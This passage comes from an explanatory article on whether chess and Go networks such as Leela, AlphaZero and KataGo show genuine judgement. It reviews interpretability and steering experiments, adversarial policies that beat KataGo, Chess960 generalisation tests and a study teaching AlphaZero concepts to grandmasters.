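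Finally, a probe predicted the destination of the third ply with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights. Alone, this result would show only that Leela represents the information, but together with the interventions it is strong evidence that Leela uses information about future moves to solve hard puzzles.

### How far the look-ahead reaches

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh plies. The fifth had a measurable influence in most types of puzzle. A probe predicted the seventh better than chance but with low accuracy, so the seventh is probably near the limit of look-ahead.

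Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the policy was about evenly divided between two good lines of play. Disrupting the third ply of one line often raised the probability of the first move of the other. This suggests that the network compares alternatives instead of following a single line.

The results were different for the opponent's replies, the second and fourth plies. Probes could find information about them, but patching their destination squares had no significant direct effect when no other move ended on those squares. The network may use this information in ways that patching one square cannot reveal. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles were mostly obvious. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse, so the policy should still favor it.

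It is uncertain whether any of this should be called planning. Cruz found that the network's behaviour depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues studied mattered most when the opponent's reply was a capture on the square of the first move. It also mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate. Cruz concludes that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned thousands of short combinations as patterns might also store each pattern's later moves on their squares.

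Either way, the finding makes positional judgement harder to assess. Researchers usually separate a network's judgement from calculation by running it without search, but Leela's network seems to do some short calculation of its own. To test positional judgement, they still have to choose positions that a few forcing moves do not settle.

### Solutions that disappear

Even a correct calculation inside the network may not decide the move. Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. To see which move it would choose partway through, they switched off the contributions of all the later layers and read the policy from what remained. When these partial networks played each other, choosing the move with the highest probability each time, they got the following ratings:

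| Last layer in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 (counting from 0) favoured a check, layer 12 favoured a slower rook move, and only the full network chose the winning knight sacrifice.

In many other puzzles, the solution appeared partway through the network and then disappeared. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved. They also required the full network to assign more than 50 per cent probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. The network could therefore complete the winning line if someone played the first move.

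The player gave up material in 87.3 per cent of the solutions to the forgotten puzzles, and the correct moves were checks in 76.9 per cent of cases and captures in 77.9 per cent. Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate, about half of those on the player's second move. The full network instead chose a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of the puzzles.

The middle layers may have found these moves by luck, since they tend to favour captures and checks and so will sometimes choose a winning sacrifice without calculating anything. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe predicted the third ply with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in the solved puzzles. In one example, setting the single attention weight to zero reduced the probability of the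 correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole set, although it may account for some of the puzzles. Removing that weight displaced the correct move in 29.9 per cent of the puzzles where patching detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. In the others, the move must have had further support, which could include other calculation or a general preference for forcing moves.

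The timing of the change also suggests an override. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranked first just before the last step of the last layer.

### The value output disagrees with the policy

The network's value output usually favours the solution. Sandmann and colleagues had the network evaluate the positions after the correct move and after the move it chose. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, it gave the player a higher winning probability after the correct move than after its own.

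A network's policy can therefore rank one move first while its evaluation favours another, so a test of only the policy's first choice can underestimate what the network has learned. The network evaluated new positions, one ply closer to the end of the combination, where the win is easier to detect, so this result does not show that the value output already reflected the win in the original position. Comparing the values after every legal move is a one-ply search, which also strengthened the Leela network that Monroe and colleagues tested.

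### Steering against safety

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used terms from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation, such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much the policy's moves would change a term on average:

preference = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before)]

where π(m) is the probability of move m and c is the term, from the point of view of the player to move. Suppose a layer gives 60 per cent to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 centipawns and 40 per cent to one that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10, or 8 centipawns.

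The early and middle layers favoured moves that exposed the opponent's king or created threats. The later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. By the end, the preferences for attack and defence were about equal, so the full network plays more defensively than its earlier layers but does not clearly put safety first.

To test whether this shift causes the override, Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activity, a technique called steering. They used positions from ordinary games to calculate the direction in layer 13 that most increases the policy's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then shifted the layer's activity in the opposite direction by half its average size. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

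On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent when the researchers chose the strength of the shift on one half and tested it on the other. Shifts in fifty random directions did much worse under the same procedure, so the gain depends on the direction of the shift.

This is good evidence that the preference for safety keeps the network from playing many of these solutions. But steering also solves puzzles that no layer had solved. On the general set, it recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. In total, the network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed without steering, and failed 129 that it had solved. These figures imply that about 280 of the gains were forgotten puzzles and about 240 were puzzles that no layer had solved, so in nearly half of the gains there was no earlier first choice to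 restore. The simplest explanation is that the shift makes the network favour riskier moves, which helps in puzzles because most of their solutions are forcing.

The label "safety" is also approximate. Sandmann and colleagues measured it with Stockfish's terms, and steering with some other terms helped too, though less consistently. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but intervened on only one, and they do not explain in detail how the network implements the preference.

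### What search repairs

The policy learns to imitate the results of search, so it might have learned the override from them. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the policy would have learned to play the solutions. They probably never did, so the network seems to be applying a preference that works in its training games to positions where that preference fails.

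The full engine corrects most of these mistakes when it has enough time, because once the search has tried the solution, the move's high value leads the search to visit it more. When Sandmann and colleagues took the policy from layer 13 instead of the last layer, the engine needed less search to solve the forgotten puzzles. For puzzles that the full network already solved, the search was more efficient with the last layer's policy.

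Search works well here because the consequences appear within a few moves. It would have more trouble correcting a network that prefers quiet moves in a blocked position where it should open the centre, because the benefit may appear only after more moves than the search examines.

### Judgement or habit

The forgotten puzzles are tactical, so they do not measure positional understanding directly, but they show that a preference for quiet moves can be mistaken for it. If Leela passes up a sacrifice to improve a piece, an observer might praise its patience, even though an earlier layer had already found a forced win.

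The preference for safe moves usually helps the network. Adding the last layer raised its rating by about 600 points, even though most of the override happens there. That layer does much more than make play safer, so the gain does not measure the value of caution alone, but a gain this large would be unlikely if the preference did serious harm. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are mistakes, so avoiding them is sensible for a player that cannot check every one.

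*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study by Schut and colleagues, includes a position where most players would continue their attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays a quiet move, returning its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which the researchers describe as the only plan that keeps the advantage. A player with good judgement would choose this move, but so might one that habitually plays quiet moves, so a single position cannot show which kind of player AlphaZero is.

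Judgement, unlike habit, should change with the position. If a quiet move is right in 95 of every 100 ordinary positions, a player who always chooses the quiet move will be right 95 per cent of the time and seem to have excellent judgement. A better test would use pairs of nearly identical positions in which a small difference makes a sacrifice work in one and fail in the other. The habitual player would score 50 per cent. Leela would certainly score higher, since it solves most puzzles, but its errors would show how strong the habit is. If it declined many sound sacrifices and rarely played an unsound one, it would be too cautious.

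A test of positional judgement should use pairs in which both moves are quiet. Moving a knight to an outpost might be right in one position but pointless in the other, where an enemy pawn can drive it away. Reading the policy after each layer would show whether it favours the right plan in earlier layers but not in the final output, as happens with sacrifices. Steering could then test whether a general preference, such as one for outposts, was responsible.

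## Does the judgement survive in unfamiliar positions?

A network may evaluate a position correctly because it trained on thousands of similar ones, without using whatever makes the position good or bad. In familiar positions, general judgement and familiarity produce the same evaluation. They give different evaluations in positions that look unlike the training games but follow the same principles, such as one with a blocked bishop in an unusual pawn formation. Such positions are an especially suitable test for programs that learn from their own games, because a plan they never try stays unfamiliar however long they train.

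### Ladders

In Go, connected stones form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. A ladder begins when a group has one liberty left. Its owner extends into that point, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. The group is back to one liberty, and the sequence repeats one step further along a diagonal. If the group reaches the edge of the board, the attacker captures it. If it connects to a stone of its own colour along the way, it escapes, which usually badly damages the attacker's position.

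*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that many Go programs misjudge ladders, especially early in the game, sometimes even with thousands of simulations a move. Lovering and colleagues mention the same weakness in AlphaZero. Beginners learn to read ladders in their heads, which is easy because neither side has a real choice along the way. But a ladder can last for dozens of moves, and its result can depend on one stone at the far side of the board. A judgement based on nearby stones will often be wrong, and a search that spreads its simulations over many moves may not follow the ladder to its end.

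Ladders are tactical, so this failure concerns calculation more than positional judgement. To deal with it, KataGo's developer, David Wu, added ordinary code that works out ladders and passes the results to the network. KataGo's success with ladders is therefore no evidence that its network learned the principle. This kind of repair works only for weaknesses that someone has already noticed.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

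Wang and colleagues searched for unknown weaknesses by training a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They used AlphaZero's method with two changes. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing random moves against an early version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers matched it against a later version or one with more search.

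Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, but only by exploiting the scoring. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game under computer rules that count stones a human scorer would remove as dead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained another adversary.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group in a ring around some of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary used 600 simulations a move and won most of its games at every level of search, even without the restriction on passing:

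| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary's win rate against KataGo at that setting has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, but the adversary clearly wins often. The adversary also loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go.

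KataGo typically estimated its winning chance at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. More search helps so little because it relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network rates the ring as safe until the capture is almost complete.

Wu suggests that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone and, in a ring, counts the same liberties again each time the information goes around. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity in two positions that differed by a single stone, with the ring broken in only one. The activity was similar up to layer 25 and then diverged in a few parts of layer 26. Later training against the attack changed the same parts. This locates the problem but does not confirm Wu's explanation, because nobody changed those activations to see whether KataGo's moves improved.

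### People and other programs

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs that learned by self-play. These rates probably understate the shared weakness, because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies.

People did much better. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of their games on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have used the method to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The weakness therefore does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or on access to KataGo's network.

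### How the defences fared

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For one of these, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly. In every case they could train an adversary that won a substantial share of games. The table includes Wang and colleagues' test from May 2023,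 and *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, supplies the 27 per cent:

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
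| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used rings, which varied in size, location and the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues say that people find the differences subtle and the rings about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against, but this did not protect it from the next. The transformer's failure shows that the older type of network is not the sole cause, and the researchers suspect self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never need to learn when a ring is in danger.

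They also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings of stones. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The adversary that exploits this won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo using 512 simulations, but did much worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

More recent evidence is anecdotal. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news item from August, quotes Ke Jie, winner of eight world titles, as saying on a live stream that people can beat the best programs by "playing dumb" with chaotic moves. He did not describe a test, so his remark does not show how the latest KataGo would do.

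### Stones that should not matter

An adversary has to steer the game towards a position that the program misjudges. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead takes positions from existing games and adds one or two stones where they make no difference, such as deep inside one player's territory, so the best move should stay the same.

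The examiner was KataGo with 800 simulations. An added stone counted as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimate of the winning probability by at most 10 percentage points. An attack on the choice of move succeeded if the program chose a good move before the change and, after it, one that lowered the estimate by at least 50 percentage points. Since the added stone might mislead the examiner too, the examiner was made to consider the original best move in the altered position.

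In each of 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, played against itself, adding stones to the board could make KataGo's network choose a losing move when it played without search. With 50 simulations, this worked in 13 of the games (68 per cent). The added stones could also make its evaluation wrong by at least 50 points in 11 games. Three amateur players checked 100 examples from across the experiments and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them. They recognised all of the bad moves chosen without search, but only 70 per cent of those chosen with it.

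A game counted as a failure if even one of its altered positions caused an error, and each game offered about 600,000 such positions on average, so these rates do not measure how often KataGo errs. They do show that a stronger program can be less robust. KataGo wins more than 99 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, but its evaluation was easier to disturb.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. The network also receives the most recent moves, which now include a pointless one that KataGo would be unlikely to choose. Lan and colleagues found that the order of moves matters. When they averaged the policy's output over two orders, the success rate fell from 84 to 58 per cent for attacks with one stone, and from 100 to 89 per cent for attacks with up to two. Part of the problem is therefore the unfamiliar move history rather than the board, but most of the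 attacks still worked.

Wang and colleagues also composed a position in which Black can win by following one simple rule, but must do so without a mistake for many moves. If White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects them; otherwise Black connects any other pair. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 per cent of the games.

### Chess with shuffled pieces

Chess960 offers unfamiliar positions that were not designed to make a system fail. Both sides start with their back-rank pieces in the same random order, with the bishops on opposite colours and the king between the rooks. According to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), Bobby Fischer proposed the variant in 1996 to remove the advantage of memorised openings. Open files and knight outposts are still worth as much as in ordinary chess.

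Lomasov and colleagues used it to test the 270-million-parameter network whose concepts they had probed. Players rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions from strong Chess960 games, 40 for each of six strategic ideas. The researchers trained three types of probe on ordinary positions and tested them on the new ones. These are the results for the most accurate type:

| Idea | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
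|---|---|---|
| Queenside pawn advances | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Kingside pawn advances | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe a drop of 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. Across all three types of probe, the drop averaged 7.6 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 11.7. With 40 positions for each idea, the individual figures are imprecise, but accuracy fell for all six ideas with every type of probe, so the drop is probably real.

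The drop in accuracy may have more to do with the probes than with the network, since the probes may have learned to detect features that accompany an idea in ordinary chess but not in Chess960. When the researchers trained and tested probes on a mixture of the two, the most accurate type averaged 82.8 per cent, slightly above its 82.1 per cent for ordinary chess alone. This is encouraging, although the mixture may have been mostly ordinary positions. A useful control would be to repeat the test on an untrained network. If probes trained on that network lost as much accuracy, the drop would not be evidence about what the original network had learned from training.

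### Do memorised openings explain the fall in strength?

Lomasov and colleagues also cite a collapse in the network's playing strength. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, who created the network, measured this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), but on a much smaller version with 9 million parameters. That version was rated 2054 in ordinary blitz on Lichess and 1539 in Chess960. On a single scale, a gap of 515 points would mean an expected score of about 5 per cent for the lower-rated player. But Lichess rates Chess960 separately, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

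Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, give a better comparison. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to imitate Stockfish's moves and had it play 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished ahead of three of them in ordinary chess but only one in Chess960. Its Elo rating relative to the average of these opponents was about 240 points lower in Chess960 than in ordinary chess.

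The network's knowledge of the rules carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than its judgement. From Chess960 starting positions, 96.5 per cent of its moves were legal, even though the researchers did not restrict it to legal moves, so it had clearly learned more than fixed sequences. In artificial positions with up to 15 white knights, 90.2 per cent of its moves were legal, but only 2 per cent matched Stockfish's first choice.

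The network plausibly lost strength because it had learned how pieces work together in their usual places, and this knowledge transfers only partly to the middlegames that Chess960 produces. Memorised opening moves are a poor explanation, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 tournament, so the network never had to play the opening itself. Ruoss and colleagues had also removed duplicate positions from their training data, which Mészáros and colleagues adapted, so a network would have seen each common opening position only a handful of times.

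People may also play worse in unfamiliar positions. Against opponents on Lichess, the network was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so they lose strength along with the network, while Stockfish searches for the best move in both games. However, the researchers could not choose the opponents, and the two ratings come from different pools of players. The network was rated above 48.5 per cent of players in ordinary chess and 42.9 per cent in Chess960.

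### Missing understanding or a blind spot?

These failures may mean that the programs never understood the positions they judged correctly. Someone who knows why a group of stones is safe can apply the same reasoning to a group that forms a ring. Amateurs can do this, but KataGo still cannot do it reliably, even after millions of games and training on many examples of such groups.

The opposing reading is that every expert has blind spots, and that rare errors leave ordinary judgement intact. Such rings hardly ever occur in normal games, and players had used KataGo for years without exploiting them. Training the adversary took the equivalent of six years on a single graphics processor. Nobody can practise that long against a grandmaster who never learns from defeat, so we don't know what a similar search would find in people.

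KataGo's ordinary play is still strong. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. According to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points. He also won the third, by eleven and a half, according to the Korean report *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). In the second game he chose an opening that settled much of the board early and then protected his lead, without using a ring. A program with poor judgement in ordinary positions could not give the best human player such a start and still win a game.

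The two readings partly concern different senses of understanding. KataGo's evaluations are accurate in the positions that normal play produces, but they evidently don't rest on a general idea of when a group is safe. The comparison with human blind spots would be more convincing if people also needed special training to avoid losing rings, but a person who loses a ring once will usually recognise the next one, whatever its shape.

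It is less clear how far the problem extends. A comment on the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* contrasts two possibilities: KataGo may almost have the right concepts, apart from one or two bugs, or it may have a very large number of misjudgements. The computing power needed to develop new attacks could help to decide between them, because it should rise with each repair if KataGo has only a few faults. The evidence so far is mixed. After the nine rounds of training, one new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on KataGo, won 81 per cent of its games at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

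Another test would be to train KataGo on small rings near the edge and then give it large ones in the centre. If it had lacked one general idea and the training taught it that idea, it should handle both. The nine rounds suggest that it would not handle both, but the adversaries in those rounds were searching for any attack that still worked. A fixed set of new rings, each paired with a position in which one stone breaks the ring, would measure how often KataGo is wrong instead of whether it can ever be beaten.

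A researcher could give masters and a network without search the same quiet middlegames, half from ordinary chess and half from Chess960. The two halves should match in material and difficulty, and neither player should still be able to castle, since castling from unusual squares is unfamiliar too. If the masters' accuracy fell as much as the network's on the Chess960 positions, the drop would not show that the network's understanding of chess is less general than theirs. If only the network got worse, its judgement would depend more on familiarity than theirs does.

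## Can the system's knowledge be taught or explained to people?

KataGo's trouble with rings suggests that some of its knowledge works only in familiar positions. Another test of whether a system's knowledge is general is to teach it to people and see whether they handle new positions better. If they don't improve, that proves little, because the teaching or the learner may be at fault.

Go provides informal evidence that people do learn from these systems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Marc Lanctot, one of the developers of AlphaGo, citing a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues which found that human players had improved since AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But players also gained strong programs to train with and could memorise the programs' openings, so the improvement does not show how much they understood. A controlled test requires teaching players a particular idea and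 then measuring whether they can use it.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut and colleagues tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people do not, and to teach them to people. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps another player solve a task. They began with 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself and took the 3,974 positions in which the final network and a version 75 Elo points weaker preferred different moves. The stronger network's choices in these positions probably reflect something it learned late in training.

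For each position they ran AlphaZero's search and compared the line it chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activity that separates the two:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activity of one layer t plies into the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the activity at the same point in a rejected line, and the dot means a weighted sum of the activations, as in a linear probe. The procedure picks the direction with the smallest total weight among those that meet the condition, which sets most weights to zero. For plans that prevent something, it reverses the inequality.

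Suppose the layer had only three activations:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 |

The direction (1, 0, 0) gives 3 against 1 at the first step and 4 against 2 at the second, so it separates the lines with a single activation. (A direction of all zeros would also satisfy the inequality, so a working version of the procedure has to require some minimum gap.)

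The real layers are much larger. One of the two that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations, while a single position gives at most a few dozen conditions, so a great many directions satisfy them. Most of these directions probably represent nothing that applies beyond that position.

### The two filters

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the same direction separates the chosen line from a rejected one. For the student, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

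A weak student might improve after any lesson from a stronger teacher, so a control group trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less. For some concepts, brief training on a small set of examples brought the student to a level that self-play had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach. However, students taught a concept also did better than the control group on random positions, so part of the benefit came from generally better training material and not from the concept itself.

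The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activity on AlphaZero's games than from the activity on grandmaster games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

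This is weak evidence that people lack a concept. The directions came from AlphaZero's games, which favours AlphaZero in the comparison. An idea may also be rare in grandmaster games because grandmasters know it and reject it. Grandmasters had trouble with the resulting puzzles, which is better evidence that the concepts are new to them.

### Four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world titles or ranked among the world's best. Each studied three or four concepts, which differed between players. They first spent two hours choosing moves in four puzzles per concept. They then had an hour to study AlphaZero's main lines for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words or labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they had two hours to solve four new puzzles per concept.

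An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's written comments did not contain faulty reasoning. The preprint gives percentages, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version, adds the counts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
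| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In the preprint, the fourth player's score after the lesson is 44 per cent, which fits 7 of 16 puzzles and would make the total 24 of 52.

If the puzzles were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty. But four puzzles on the same concept are probably not independent, so it is safer to count by concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12 according to the journal version. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors, not the seven implied by 0.12.

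Five of the 11 extra solutions came from the first grandmaster. The other three grandmasters improved from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. Leaving out the best pupil is a harsh test, but it shows how much the result depends on one person.

### A concept that one player learned

Schut and colleagues describe one of the concepts as using tactical threats to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's. The first grandmaster to study it solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterward.

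In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker. In one line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and this sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it isn't.

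After the lesson, the same player found a bishop move to b3 that ties a rook to defending a pawn before White starts play on the other side of the board. In another new puzzle, the player found a bishop move to c6 that prevents a pawn advance. Both moves fit the description, but so do many good quiet moves. According to the journal version, it may not be clear what the example positions have in common or what makes them a distinct concept.

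The puzzle with the bishop on g5 also shows how hard it is to separate concepts from calculation. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on Lichess, questions how much the grandmasters learned. It argues that strong players know the idea of provoking a weakness and may see it in a position, but miss one critical move further along. On this view, the grandmasters failed the first puzzles because AlphaZero calculates better.

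That plausibly explains the low scores before the lesson. It explains the improvement less well, because nobody gets better at calculating in an hour. The players must have learned something about which moves were worth considering.

### A concept that another player did not learn

Another concept involves playing for space and active pieces when behind in material. Before the lesson, a grandmaster correctly advanced a pawn to g4 in a puzzle on this concept and later admired the slow build-up in AlphaZero's line. In a puzzle after the lesson, AlphaZero advanced a pawn to a4. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply by moving a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero's line advances the same pawn twice more, which weakens Black's pawns and leaves the rook badly placed.

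Schut and colleagues noticed that after the lesson, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, disagreeing with AlphaZero's evaluation of it. A lesson can therefore teach people to consider an idea without changing how much weight they give it. In positional judgement, deciding how much weight to give an idea is often harder than thinking of it.

It is also possible that the grandmaster was right, since "correct" here means AlphaZero's move. Before including a puzzle, Schut and colleagues had AlphaZero play out the position against itself and checked that the results matched its evaluation. This guards against large errors but not against errors that both sides share. They did not require the chosen move to be clearly better than the others, because that requirement would have favoured tactical puzzles.

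In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw at once with a pawn move to g4. A grandmaster called this the worst drawing move in practice because the other drawing moves set the opponent harder problems. Riis makes a similar argument about drawn positions. By the study's standard, a player who chose one of those other moves would be wrong. If the aim is to help people play better, the study needed a second score, such as how much each answer loses according to an unrelated engine.

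### Teaching or priming?

The main weakness is that the journal version reports no comparison group that was not taught the concepts. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random between the first and last stages, so differences in difficulty should not favour either stage. But the players may have improved for reasons unrelated to the concepts. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, they could have learned simply that the obvious move is usually wrong and that a quiet, strange-looking move is often right. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming, but think top players are less susceptible to it because they already search for unusual ideas.

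In "Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap", the experiment with networks had the right control, since some student networks learned from random positions. The equivalent for people would be to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult puzzles that do not share a concept. If they improved as much as those who studied puzzles with a shared concept, AlphaZero's games would still be good teaching material, but the directions found in its activity would have contributed nothing. Because the four grandmasters in the study learned different concepts, each could also have tried some of the others' puzzles at the end, to test whether the lesson helped only with the concepts in it.

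Such a study would have to be much larger. Suppose that priming accounts for half of the gain, so that players with the control lesson would score 36 per cent and the others 47 per cent. Detecting this difference four times out of five would require about 300 puzzles in each group, or more than 20 grandmasters per group at 12 to 16 puzzles a player. Schut and colleagues fairly describe their study as a proof of concept. It shows that AlphaZero's lines can probably help elite players predict its moves, but not that the players acquired the particular concepts the method had found.

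### Plans in words

The grandmasters had to work out the ideas from moves alone. Most players need an explanation in words, and *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) tested whether engine analysis can be turned into one. As Press and Golubev describe the procedure, an engine builds a small tree from its own best moves and several strong replies. A language model turns the tree into a written plan, and a person or another language model uses the plan to play on from the position. Stockfish then scores the resulting positions.

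This is close to the ideal test, because it measures whether the words help someone play. Cui and colleagues found the approach promising for both human and computer readers, but they also found that descriptions that use only chess concepts have limits. "Improve your worst piece," for example, does not specify which square to use. They warn against relying on language models in place of human readers, and against testing only the main line, since a plan may fail if the opponent plays something else.

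However, the plan applies to only one starting position, so a player can follow it successfully without learning anything that would help in the next game.

### Scoring an explanation

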